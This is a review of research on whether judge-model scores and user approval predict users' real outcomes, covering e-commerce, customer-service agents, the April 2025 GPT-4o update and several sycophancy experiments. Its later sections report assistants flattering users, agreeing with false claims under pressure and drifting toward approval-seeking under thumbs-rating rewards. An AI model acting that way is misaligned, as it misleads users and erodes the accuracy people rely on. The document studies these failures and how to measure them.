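| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Has the wrong style or format for the user | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores a requirement of the action | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues say that their first evaluation could not detect any of these problems. That seems slightly too strong, because one of its measures, how well a report followed its actions, overlaps with the last problem in the table. Most of the other problems do depend on the user. For example, a profile statement can cite a paper correctly and still describe the work in words the user would never choose.

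The researchers tested whether judge models would find these problems if told what to look for. They gave four models a definition of each problem, six examples and everything the user had seen, then asked whether the user would be satisfied. None of the four did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the definitions didn't help.

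The test's design makes this result less damning than it sounds. The researchers combined each disliked output with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one chosen for its similar style, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. A judge that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and accepted 70% of the liked ones would also be right 67% of the time, even though its verdicts would be informative. Matching on style also removed differences that might have helped a judge in ordinary use. The sample was also small, with about 280 dislikes spread over at least nine problems.

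The study is good evidence that a judge model with no special training can't replace these users' own ratings. It doesn't show that such judges' scores are unrelated to satisfaction, and people outside computer science might have had different complaints. The interviews have clearer implications than the judge test, because they revealed faults that nobody had thought to measure.

### User feedback in an online shop

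A much larger study, *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026), analysed about 150,000 interactions between ordinary customers and an assistant that answers product questions on Trendyol, Türkiye's largest e-commerce platform. Customers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could choose a reason if they were dissatisfied. Four judge models from 2024 and 2025 then gave their own verdicts. Customers were satisfied 77.2% of the time.

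| Judge | Answers it rated satisfactory | Agreement with the customer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 |

Three of the four judges came within 3.4 percentage points of the overall satisfaction rate. But always guessing "satisfied" would have matched the customer 77.2% of the time, more often than any of them did. The judges were more useful for comparing groups of questions. Customers were less satisfied when the question was about a seller instead of a product, and when the assistant had found little relevant material. All four judges gave lower ratings in both cases. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to find weak areas, but not to identify unhappy customers.

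Dissatisfied customers chose "unclear" as the reason 15.7% of the time, while no judge chose it more than 0.8% of the time. The judges chose "misleading or incorrect" in 39% to 62% of the cases they rated unsatisfactory, compared with 14.2% for customers. Each judge had to pick a single reason, so it may have detected that an answer was unclear but ranked the error as more important. A separate clarity score might have captured more of the complaints about unclear answers.

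However, customers weren't always the better judges. The judge models were given the material behind each answer and instructions to penalise unsupported claims. When that material was barely relevant, 61.1% of customers were still satisfied, but the judge models approved only 35% to 53% of the answers. Some of those customers had probably received a wrong answer without knowing it.

### Giving the judge information about the user

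If judges do badly partly because they know too little about the user, more information should help. In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, Dewan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges records of web searches, including clicks, time spent on each page and the searcher's satisfaction rating, and had them estimate how useful each page had been. In a dataset of short searches, showing judges the whole session instead of one page at a time improved the correlation with human usefulness ratings for all five models, for example from 0.29 to 0.37 for GPT-4o-mini. In a dataset of longer searches, seeing the whole session made little difference, but detailed scoring rules raised the best model's correlation from 0.38 to 0.48.

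These correlations are moderate. The judges also needed the searcher's own satisfaction rating as an input, so the method may help explain which pages satisfied someone, but it can't replace asking them.

Recommendation services have also tried giving judge models information about the user. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) found that longer user histories brought a judge's film ratings closer to people's. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) proposed scoring episodes against a written profile of the listener. According to a summary on daily.dev, the profile covers 90 days of listening, and the judge matched human judgments 75% of the time in a study with 47 users. That figure is promising but hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would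 have matched.

### When a satisfying conversation fails

Satisfaction and results can diverge completely. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied customer service agents, which are language models that can look up and change orders or bookings. Another model played the customer. Task success was decided mostly by automatic checks, such as whether the database ended up in the right state. Three people then rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the results.

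Conversations that the panel found satisfying failed about as often as conversations overall (57.5% compared with 57.3% of all 150). The panel's ratings of clarity and perceived helpfulness also correlated only weakly with success, at no more than 0.17 in either direction. Two judge models reproduced the panel's satisfaction ratings very well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. Validating those judges against human ratings would therefore not have shown a developer whether customers got what they needed.

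The panel only read the conversations, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that their flight hadn't been changed, so customers' satisfaction a week later might be a much better guide to success. But the right outcome can also be to refuse a refund that the company's policy doesn't allow, which would leave the customer dissatisfied.

The judge did much better with a different prompt, which showed it the agent's actions and the customer's goal and told it to put policy and task resolution first. Of the conversations this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set, and its AUC was 0.73. A judge that saw only the conversation and rated how it felt to the customer had an AUC of 0.49. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence each judge could see. That is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions,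 so the study can't separate the effects.

The better-informed judge ranked 25 agent set-ups in nearly the same order as the automatic checks did (correlation 0.94). But when two set-ups' success rates were within 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 50%). It would therefore reliably identify a broken agent, but could easily pick the wrong one of two good agents.

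### Quality and the user's effort

A task can also succeed at an unreasonable cost to the user. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured this in sessions where people worked with an AI assistant on travel plans, data tables, reviews of related research, or charts. They define the cost of a session as

Cost = tokens written by the user + 0.5 × tokens written by the assistant

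The assistant's tokens count for half because reading is usually faster than writing. If a user writes 400 tokens and the assistant writes 2,000, the cost is 1,400. A judge model scores the finished work from 1 to 5, and the two measures combine into

Productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. A session with quality one standard deviation above average and cost half a standard deviation below scores 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5.

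Among travel-planning sessions with the highest quality score, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a roughly 70-fold difference. A judge that scores only the finished plan would rate these sessions as equally good.

Longer sessions weren't always worse. Cost correlated with quality at +0.55 for research reviews and −0.48 for charts. In the most productive quarter of sessions, 44% of the assistant's turns included a question that clarified or redirected the work, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. Just-eval would probably score such a question low on helpfulness because it offers no solution.

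Imai and colleagues also compared the judge's quality scores with users' ratings. The first three rows cover travel plans, data tables and research reviews, and the other three cover charts.

| User's rating | Correlation with judged quality | Correlation with cost at equal quality | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome quality | 0.14 | −0.04 | 155 |
| Communication | −0.09 | −0.14 | 41 |
| Satisfaction | 0.03 | −0.24 | 184 |
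| Speed | −0.02 | −0.07 | 42 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | 0.13 | 42 |
| Confidence in the result | 0.00 | 0.41 | 42 |

The ratings were all at most weakly related to judged quality. Users were less satisfied after sessions that cost more but were of the same quality. However, users who made charts were more confident in their results, perhaps because they had put more work into them.

Imai and colleagues conclude from the weak links between user ratings and the quality score that user ratings can't replace measuring productivity. But the quality score is itself a judge score, so the weak links could equally mean that it misses what users wanted. It correlated with the researchers' own scores at 0.68 on the first three tasks and 0.74 on charts, but the researchers were outsiders using the same rubric. The judge saw the original request and the finished work, and in travel planning the request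 often left out important preferences, which could emerge later in the conversation. A plan with named flights, hotels and restaurants could meet the rubric and still ignore a traveller's wish for quiet afternoons.

The sample sizes also limit the precision of these correlations. For the 42 chart sessions, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.3, so a modest correlation with satisfaction is possible. For the 184 sessions on the other tasks taken together, the margin is about 0.14, so a strong correlation is very unlikely.

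### Preference and performance

Users don't always prefer the assistant that gets the best results. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had people collect points with an AI partner in a computer game. The partners followed fixed rules and were not language models. When targets were scarce, the partner that ignored the human player's moves produced the highest team score by a small margin, but people chose it in only 20% of pairings. They tended to prefer partners whose score was closer to their own, and disliked ones that took targets they were already chasing.

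This preference needn't be a mistake, because people may play a game partly to take part. Team scores and users' choices would still lead a developer to opposite conclusions about which partner is best.

People can also misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Balepur and colleagues cite another study of programmers, *RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), to support the point that a model can do well in offline tests without helping its users. The tools in both studies are now old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

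*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 people who played the end of an Othello game with advice from GPT-5.5 to 100 who played it without advice. The researchers had given GPT-5.5 the best next move. Both groups then played two similar positions alone.

| | With AI advice in the first game | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
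| Discs in the first game, out of 64 | 27.26 | 21.52 |
| Self-rated success in the later games | 2.95 | 2.51 |

The advice clearly improved the first game. In the later games, people who had received it finished with only 0.25 more discs on average, which could easily be chance, but they rated their own success significantly higher. A judge or user who rated the advice during the first game might well call it helpful, and that rating would be accurate for that game.

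People who often asked for the best move did better in the first game (correlation +0.38) but worse later (−0.22). Those who often explained their thinking did no better in the first game but did better later (+0.36). Li and colleagues didn't assign people to these behaviours, so more engaged players may simply have been more likely to explain their thinking.

### Scores and behaviour in live products

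The best evidence for aspect scores comes from Netflix, which uses judge models to check the short synopses that help members choose what to watch. *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) describes a separate judge for each criterion, including clarity, precision, tone and factuality. The judges agreed with creative writers at least 85% of the time.

Netflix then tested the scores against members' behaviour, a kind of test that just-eval's scores lack. It compared different synopses of the same show, so that a show's popularity couldn't create a false link between good writing and high viewing. When a synopsis scored higher, more members started the show and fewer gave up soon afterwards. Scores for precision and clarity were especially predictive. Netflix didn't vary the scores in an experiment, however, so other differences between the synopses may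 explain part of the relationship.

Netflix has also run a randomised test of text that judges had screened. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three judges to check short explanations of why the app was recommending a title. A model revised failing explanations up to three times, and the system dropped any that still failed. The test ran for five weeks with tens of millions of members and compared showing these explanations with showing none. Members who saw them watched more titles that were new to them, and more of their browsing ended with them playing something.

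The experiment shows that the explanations worked, but no group saw unscreened ones, so it can't show how much the judges' screening contributed. It also doesn't show that explanations with better scores have larger effects.

Results for web pages are less encouraging. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests, in which companies showed visitors two versions of a page and counted how many took the desired action. The model's kappa was 0.14, only slightly better than chance. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, it was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. A more expensive model did no better.

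Dooskin let the judge abstain on close calls by having it vote repeatedly on each test and counting only the predictions where one version led by a wide margin. This covered 49% of the tests and raised kappa to 0.31 on those with a significant winner. A follow-up on new tests, which counted only unanimous votes, gave a kappa of −0.10, but it had just 33 predictions, too few to settle whether abstaining helps. Dooskin works for a company that sells such predictions, which makes these poor results more credible.

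Fifteen human experts did no better than chance at the same task, though they agreed with one another fairly well (kappa = 0.53). Judgments from different models and prompts also matched one another far more closely than they matched the results. Agreement between judges, or between judges and experts, may therefore reflect shared beliefs about what makes a good page rather than knowledge of what visitors will do.

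### Which aspect scores have supporting evidence

Of the three qualities that developers cite most often, clarity has the strongest evidence, but only for Netflix synopses. A synopsis is short, has a single purpose and leads to a choice that the company can observe within minutes, none of which is true of an answer about a boiler or a tax form. In the Trendyol study, judges almost never gave lack of clarity as the reason for an unsatisfactory answer, and in customer service even people's clarity ratings were unrelated to success.

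For helpfulness, the evidence favours judges that can check a result over judges that rate how helpful an answer sounds. Bodhwani and colleagues' better-informed judge predicted success in customer service reasonably well, but its score for resolving a task is quite different from just-eval's helpfulness score, which is based on a single question and answer. No study described here tests whether a judge's engagement score, in just-eval's sense of a lively and natural tone, predicts users' satisfaction or results.

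## Testing whether approval and engagement serve users' lasting interests

Even if a judge's engagement score predicted satisfaction, a developer would still need to know whether satisfied users end up better off. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to cut off contact with his brother after an argument. He may give the answer a thumbs-up because he is pleased to be told he is right, then regret the break a year later. Approval ratings and most measures of engagement are collected too early to reflect that regret.

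### Three meanings of engagement

"Engagement" can mean the lively, natural tone that just-eval rates, or behaviour such as likes, time spent and return visits. Teachers often use the word to mean absorbed effort, as when a student works hard at a problem. A Spanish-learning app could do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

| Meaning | In the Spanish app | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
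|---|---|---|---|
| Lively style | Cheerful, natural explanations | A judge's engagement score | A cheerful explanation can be wrong |
| Behaviour | The learner opens the app every day | Likes, minutes, return visits | The learner may only be keeping up a streak |
| Absorbed effort | The learner works at building sentences | Attempts, revisions, explanations in the learner's own words | Confusing exercises also take effort |

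Evidence about one meaning of engagement doesn't apply to another, because each can change separately. Daily reminders might increase visits without affecting the tone of the lessons, and ready-made sentences might please learners while giving them less to do.

The answers that judge models score as engaging can also differ from those people respond to online. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Because some questions get far more readers than others, they ranked answers by votes within each question and sorted them into four levels. They had language models write an answer aimed at each level. Another model scored the collected and AI-written answers for logic (explicit claims and support), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (how striking the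 writing is).

When the models wrote for higher engagement, they added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, explicit logic had a weak negative association with votes, while affect and expression had stronger positive ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained predictors to estimate an answer's engagement level from its scores.

| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation with engagement level |
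|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.947 |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.759 |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.073 |

The models' notion of engagement was therefore very consistent, but useless for predicting real votes. Judge models that ranked the real answers directly did little better. Claude's rankings had an average correlation of 0.18 with the votes, and the averages for DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama were between −0.13 and zero. A simple predictor based on the logic, affect and expression scores reached 0.36. Those scores came from a DeepSeek model and agreed closely with people's scores, so the judges may detect these qualities but weigh them poorly.

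The study found only associations. Ranking answers within a question doesn't remove the advantage of posting early or having many followers. Votes are also a poor guide to which answer people choose in a direct comparison. When 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched real ones, they said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs, though they found the real answer more human-like in 93.3%. A moving story about a miracle cure could also win both votes and comparisons without benefiting readers.

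### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

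In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring ones. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought these ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

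The update did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release. The small share of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later said this was the wrong decision. On the Sunday after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

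The favourable results agreed with one another, but they weren't independent. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly on thumbs ratings was likely to do well in them. The offline evaluations didn't test for sycophancy broadly or deeply enough to catch it.

Suppose each of three tests would pass a harmful update 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same kind of harm, they will all pass it 20% of the time, and the second and third tests add nothing.

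The testers' doubts were valuable because they came from a different kind of evidence. But OpenAI's account doesn't show how often similar doubts about other updates turned out to be unfounded, so it is hard to judge, without relying on hindsight, whether the company should have followed the testers' doubts in this case. The account also gives no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The case is strong evidence that favourable approval data can accompany a bad update, but weaker evidence that the approval data caused it.

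### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Experiments can separate these effects better, because researchers decide which assistant each person uses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on scales from 1 to 7.

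| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People who got the sycophantic reply rated it higher but were less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who relied on quality ratings or users' intentions to return would have chosen the sycophantic version.

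In the real-conflict experiment, the non-sycophantic version wasn't neutral. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people becoming less sure of themselves after criticism. Nobody established who had been at fault in the conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The outcomes were intentions that participants reported straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

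Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, adding an experiment in which 801 people read replies labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Sycophantic replies again made people surer that they were right (+1.55) and less willing to repair the relationship (−1.04), and the label made no significant difference.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a better comparison. Its neutral assistant presented several perspectives, and a second model removed any affirming language from the replies. In one experiment, 500 people each briefly discussed a personal situation with three assistants (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared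 with the 33.3% expected by chance.

They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging assistant. They were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. Everyone chose after only three turns with each assistant, before they could have acted on the advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with one of the three assistants, and a control group had none. After each session, users of the sycophantic assistant found the conversation more helpful and felt better than users of the other two. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend significantly less time with other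 people, and their intellectual humility was no lower.

The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the measure was exploratory. The topics also involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where affirmation is most likely to do harm. Still, this result is the most direct evidence here that an assistant can score better after every conversation even though it does worse on something that matters outside the chat.

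### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether the same preference appears in everyday tasks. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy first and stay respectful, the soft-sycophantic version to criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic version to agree even when that made its answers less accurate. The baseline had no special instructions.

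All four were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions but differed greatly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer (second column). In the human studies, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and another 198 got feedback on two emails they had written.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions where opinion changed | Discussions where confidence fell | Gain in writing score, out of 5 | Words added to the email |
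|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.337 | 14.65 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.285 | 8.88 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.316 | 6.69 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.239 | 8.78 |

In the policy discussions, people rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than every other version. On a 5-point scale, its satisfaction rating was 0.64 points below the baseline's after adjustment, and its trust rating was 0.52 points below. But the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails.

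The writing result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The adjusted final score for the objective version was 0.027 points above the baseline's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.126 to 0.179. The average gain from first to final draft was only 0.296, so the true difference could still be more than half of that gain. A language model graded the emails, and it may have missed improvements that a customer service department or a property manager would have noticed.

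The study also illustrates the three meanings of engagement. People exchanged about the same number of messages with every version. They were least satisfied with the objective version, but they added significantly more words after its feedback than after the soft-sycophantic version's. Extra words are only a rough sign of effort.

The study measured accuracy on one set of questions and collected ratings on another, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so participants never chose between a true answer and a false one. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

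Neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the baseline. The baseline already took the user's side on 72% to 80% of questions in three tests of agreement, so more flattery may have made little difference. The other experiments fit this explanation. The sycophantic model in the real-conflict study endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and Ibrahim and colleagues created their neutral assistant by removing affirming language. The results suggest that people prefer the usual amount of affirmation to less, but they don't suggest that people want more than usual.

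Existing preference data also only weakly support the idea that people always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of paid workers' choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries.

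Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. The exceptions included invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. A judge could therefore learn to reward or penalize agreement with invalid claims, depending on which group's choices it was trained to match.

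### Approval ratings in real Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in ordinary use, studying 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential: an assistant might encourage false beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions and actions that express the user's values, such as writing every message to a partner. The most common severe form was potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and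 lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me".

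This last result follows partly from how the categories were defined, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier used. It still fits the simple explanation that people lower their rating when they notice that something went wrong, and someone who has come to believe a false story has no reason to do so.

These data can't show that disempowerment causes higher ratings. People who share a personal crisis may be more grateful for any reply than people fixing code. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across subject areas, which makes that explanation less likely, but people within one area also differ. Users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

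The classifications are uncertain too. More than 95% of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level whenever the human rating was "none", "mild" or "moderate". The ratings also measure only the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they didn't endorse in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chat to report what happened.

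Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people prefer and helps train assistants. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its picks were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so it did little to encourage or prevent the problem. A judge that agrees well with people overall could easily have the same weakness.

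### When warmth and deference are worth having

Approval still has some value, and assistants don't need to be cold. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a death in the family may want comfort, and feeling understood is a benefit even if nothing else changes. Agreement is also often correct. If a user says that a contract looks unfair and it is, inventing an objection makes the model's answer worse.

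People can also have good reasons to let an assistant decide. Most drivers who rely on satellite navigation are happy to lose the skill of navigating by the stars. Sharma and colleagues accept this kind of deference, which they compare with trusting a doctor, but see a problem when it leaves people with false beliefs, judgments that aren't their own or actions that conflict with their values. They also note that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer.

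This is a good argument against treating every warm or directive answer as a failure, but it is less convincing as a defence of sycophancy, because users may not know that an answer is sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Unlike someone who chose encouragement by asking for it, a person who wanted an honest opinion and got encouragement instead has been misled.

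In the imagined-conflict experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the verdict of the replies. The verdict had a large effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, but a friendlier tone had no significant effect. A developer can therefore aim for a warm answer that still disagrees. This may take care in training, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

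### Delayed ratings and regret

The simplest check is to ask users for the same ratings again after they have acted on an answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this. When someone finishes a chat about something like travel, shopping or a job application, the extension prompts them to rate how useful, clear, harmless, relevant, accurate and trustworthy the chat was. If it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the chat differently.

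In a two-week trial, eight people rated 182 conversations and gave follow-up ratings for 71. Trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward, often after people had checked other sources. The result for trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the tests of the six aspects were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be roughly one in four. The trial shows that the method can work, but it is too small to show how much ratings usually change.

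For a developer comparing two models, the useful figure is the change in each user's rating:

Revision = later rating − first rating

Suppose the same users of each model rate their answers twice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Straight after the answer | Two weeks later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.4 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| Model B | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 |

Immediate ratings favour model A, and later ratings favour model B. The comparison should include only people who gave both ratings, because otherwise a difference in who replied could be mistaken for a change in opinion.

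A regret question asks more directly whether the user would have wanted something else. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version, which it calls reflective endorsement:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is what actually happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of the period, and D is how dissatisfied they are with τ, judged by those preferences. D is high if the person would prefer a change that was readily available at the time. In a survey, the question could be "Knowing what you know now, would you have wanted a different answer?" It should have a follow-up about what should have been different, because people may regret a decision based on sound advice if it turned out badly through bad luck.

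Many users won't reply, which can make a regret rate nearly meaningless. Suppose a developer surveys 400 users, 160 reply and 16 of them express regret. The rate is 10% among those who replied, but among all 400 it could be from 4%, if none of the others regret anything, to 64%, if all of them do. Paying a random sample of the non-responders to answer would narrow this range.

People also can't regret a harm they never recognise. An assistant that changes someone's preferences may also change the standard by which they later judge it. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret. If someone's preferences weren't settled at first, a different answer later may be a new guess rather than a correction.

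Waiting weeks for feedback is impractical during training, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcomes of a chatbot's advice. A person or another language model rates the help only after a simulated user has consulted the chatbot, made a decision and seen the outcome. This removes the chatbot's incentive to raise false hopes to get a good immediate rating. However, the method depends on how realistic the simulated outcomes are, so a developer should compare them with follow-up data from real users.

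### Sycophancy tests and follow-up of results

A sycophancy test should include claims that deserve agreement as well as claims that don't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each claim by its validity and each answer by how strongly it challenges or validates the claim. In a simplified form, a developer could report two rates:

Inappropriate agreement = false claims left unchallenged / all false claims

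Inappropriate pushback = true claims challenged / all true claims

Suppose one model leaves 30% of false claims unchallenged and challenges 5% of true ones, while another leaves 8% of false claims unchallenged and challenges 40% of true ones. The second model is less sycophantic, but many users would find it tiresome, often with good reason. Claims about values or private experience need separate treatment, since there may be no fact to check them against.

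Some tests don't need a known right answer. Naveed and Fain described 1,591 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model told both sides they weren't at fault. The hard-sycophantic version did this for 62.7% of the conflicts, the baseline for 24.6% and the objective version for 19.4%. Sometimes neither side is to blame, so the ideal rate may not be zero, but a large rise after an update would be a warning sign. Naveed and Fain also compared a model's feedback on the same piece of work with and without the user saying they really liked it. Excluding ties, the baseline was more positive with the statement in 94.7% of comparisons.

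The wording of a judge's instructions also needs checking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that could lead a judge to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect was modest, and they had selected values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The result is still a reason to give the sycophancy test its own judge instead of adding "supportive" to the definition of helpfulness or engagement.

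Finally, a developer can track what happens to users. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a workable model. They randomly assigned people to assistants, included a group without one, and asked participants about their lives outside the chat as well as about the assistant. A developer might measure missed payments and savings after three months for a budgeting assistant, or, for one that gives relationship advice, whether users had the conversation they were planning and how they later felt about it.

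Such trials need many people because the effects may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people. A difference as large as the one in social satisfaction, where d was 0.20, requires 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per group. In that trial, 15.7% of the people using an assistant didn't complete all 12 sessions. With similar losses, a developer would have to recruit about 475 people per group to end up with 400.
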